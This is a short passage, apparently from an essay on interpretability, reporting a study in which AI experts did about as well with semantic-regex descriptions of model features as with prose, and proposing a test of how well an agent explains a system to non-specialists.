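People can learn new notations too. Boggust and colleagues gave 24 AI experts descriptions of 12 features and asked them to write, for each feature, phrases that would activate it and one that narrowly would not. After a short introduction and one example, the experts did at least as well with semantic regexes as with prose on 9 of the 12 features. For the "p.m." feature, everyone who saw the semantic regex included "p.m." in their phrases, while one person who saw the prose took it to mean any time in the evening. Prose worked better for a feature that fires on days of the week within full sentences, because the semantic regex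 led many people to write just "Monday".

These participants were specialists, as were the chess grandmasters, and the researchers had chosen features that had accurate descriptions of both kinds. A regulator or a buyer might find the new notation harder. To measure this, researchers could let an agent study a familiar and an unfamiliar version of the same system for as long as it needs, then have people predict the system's outputs from the agent's reports. If the agent did equally well on both versions but the people did not, the remaining gap would come from how the agent explains what it has learned.
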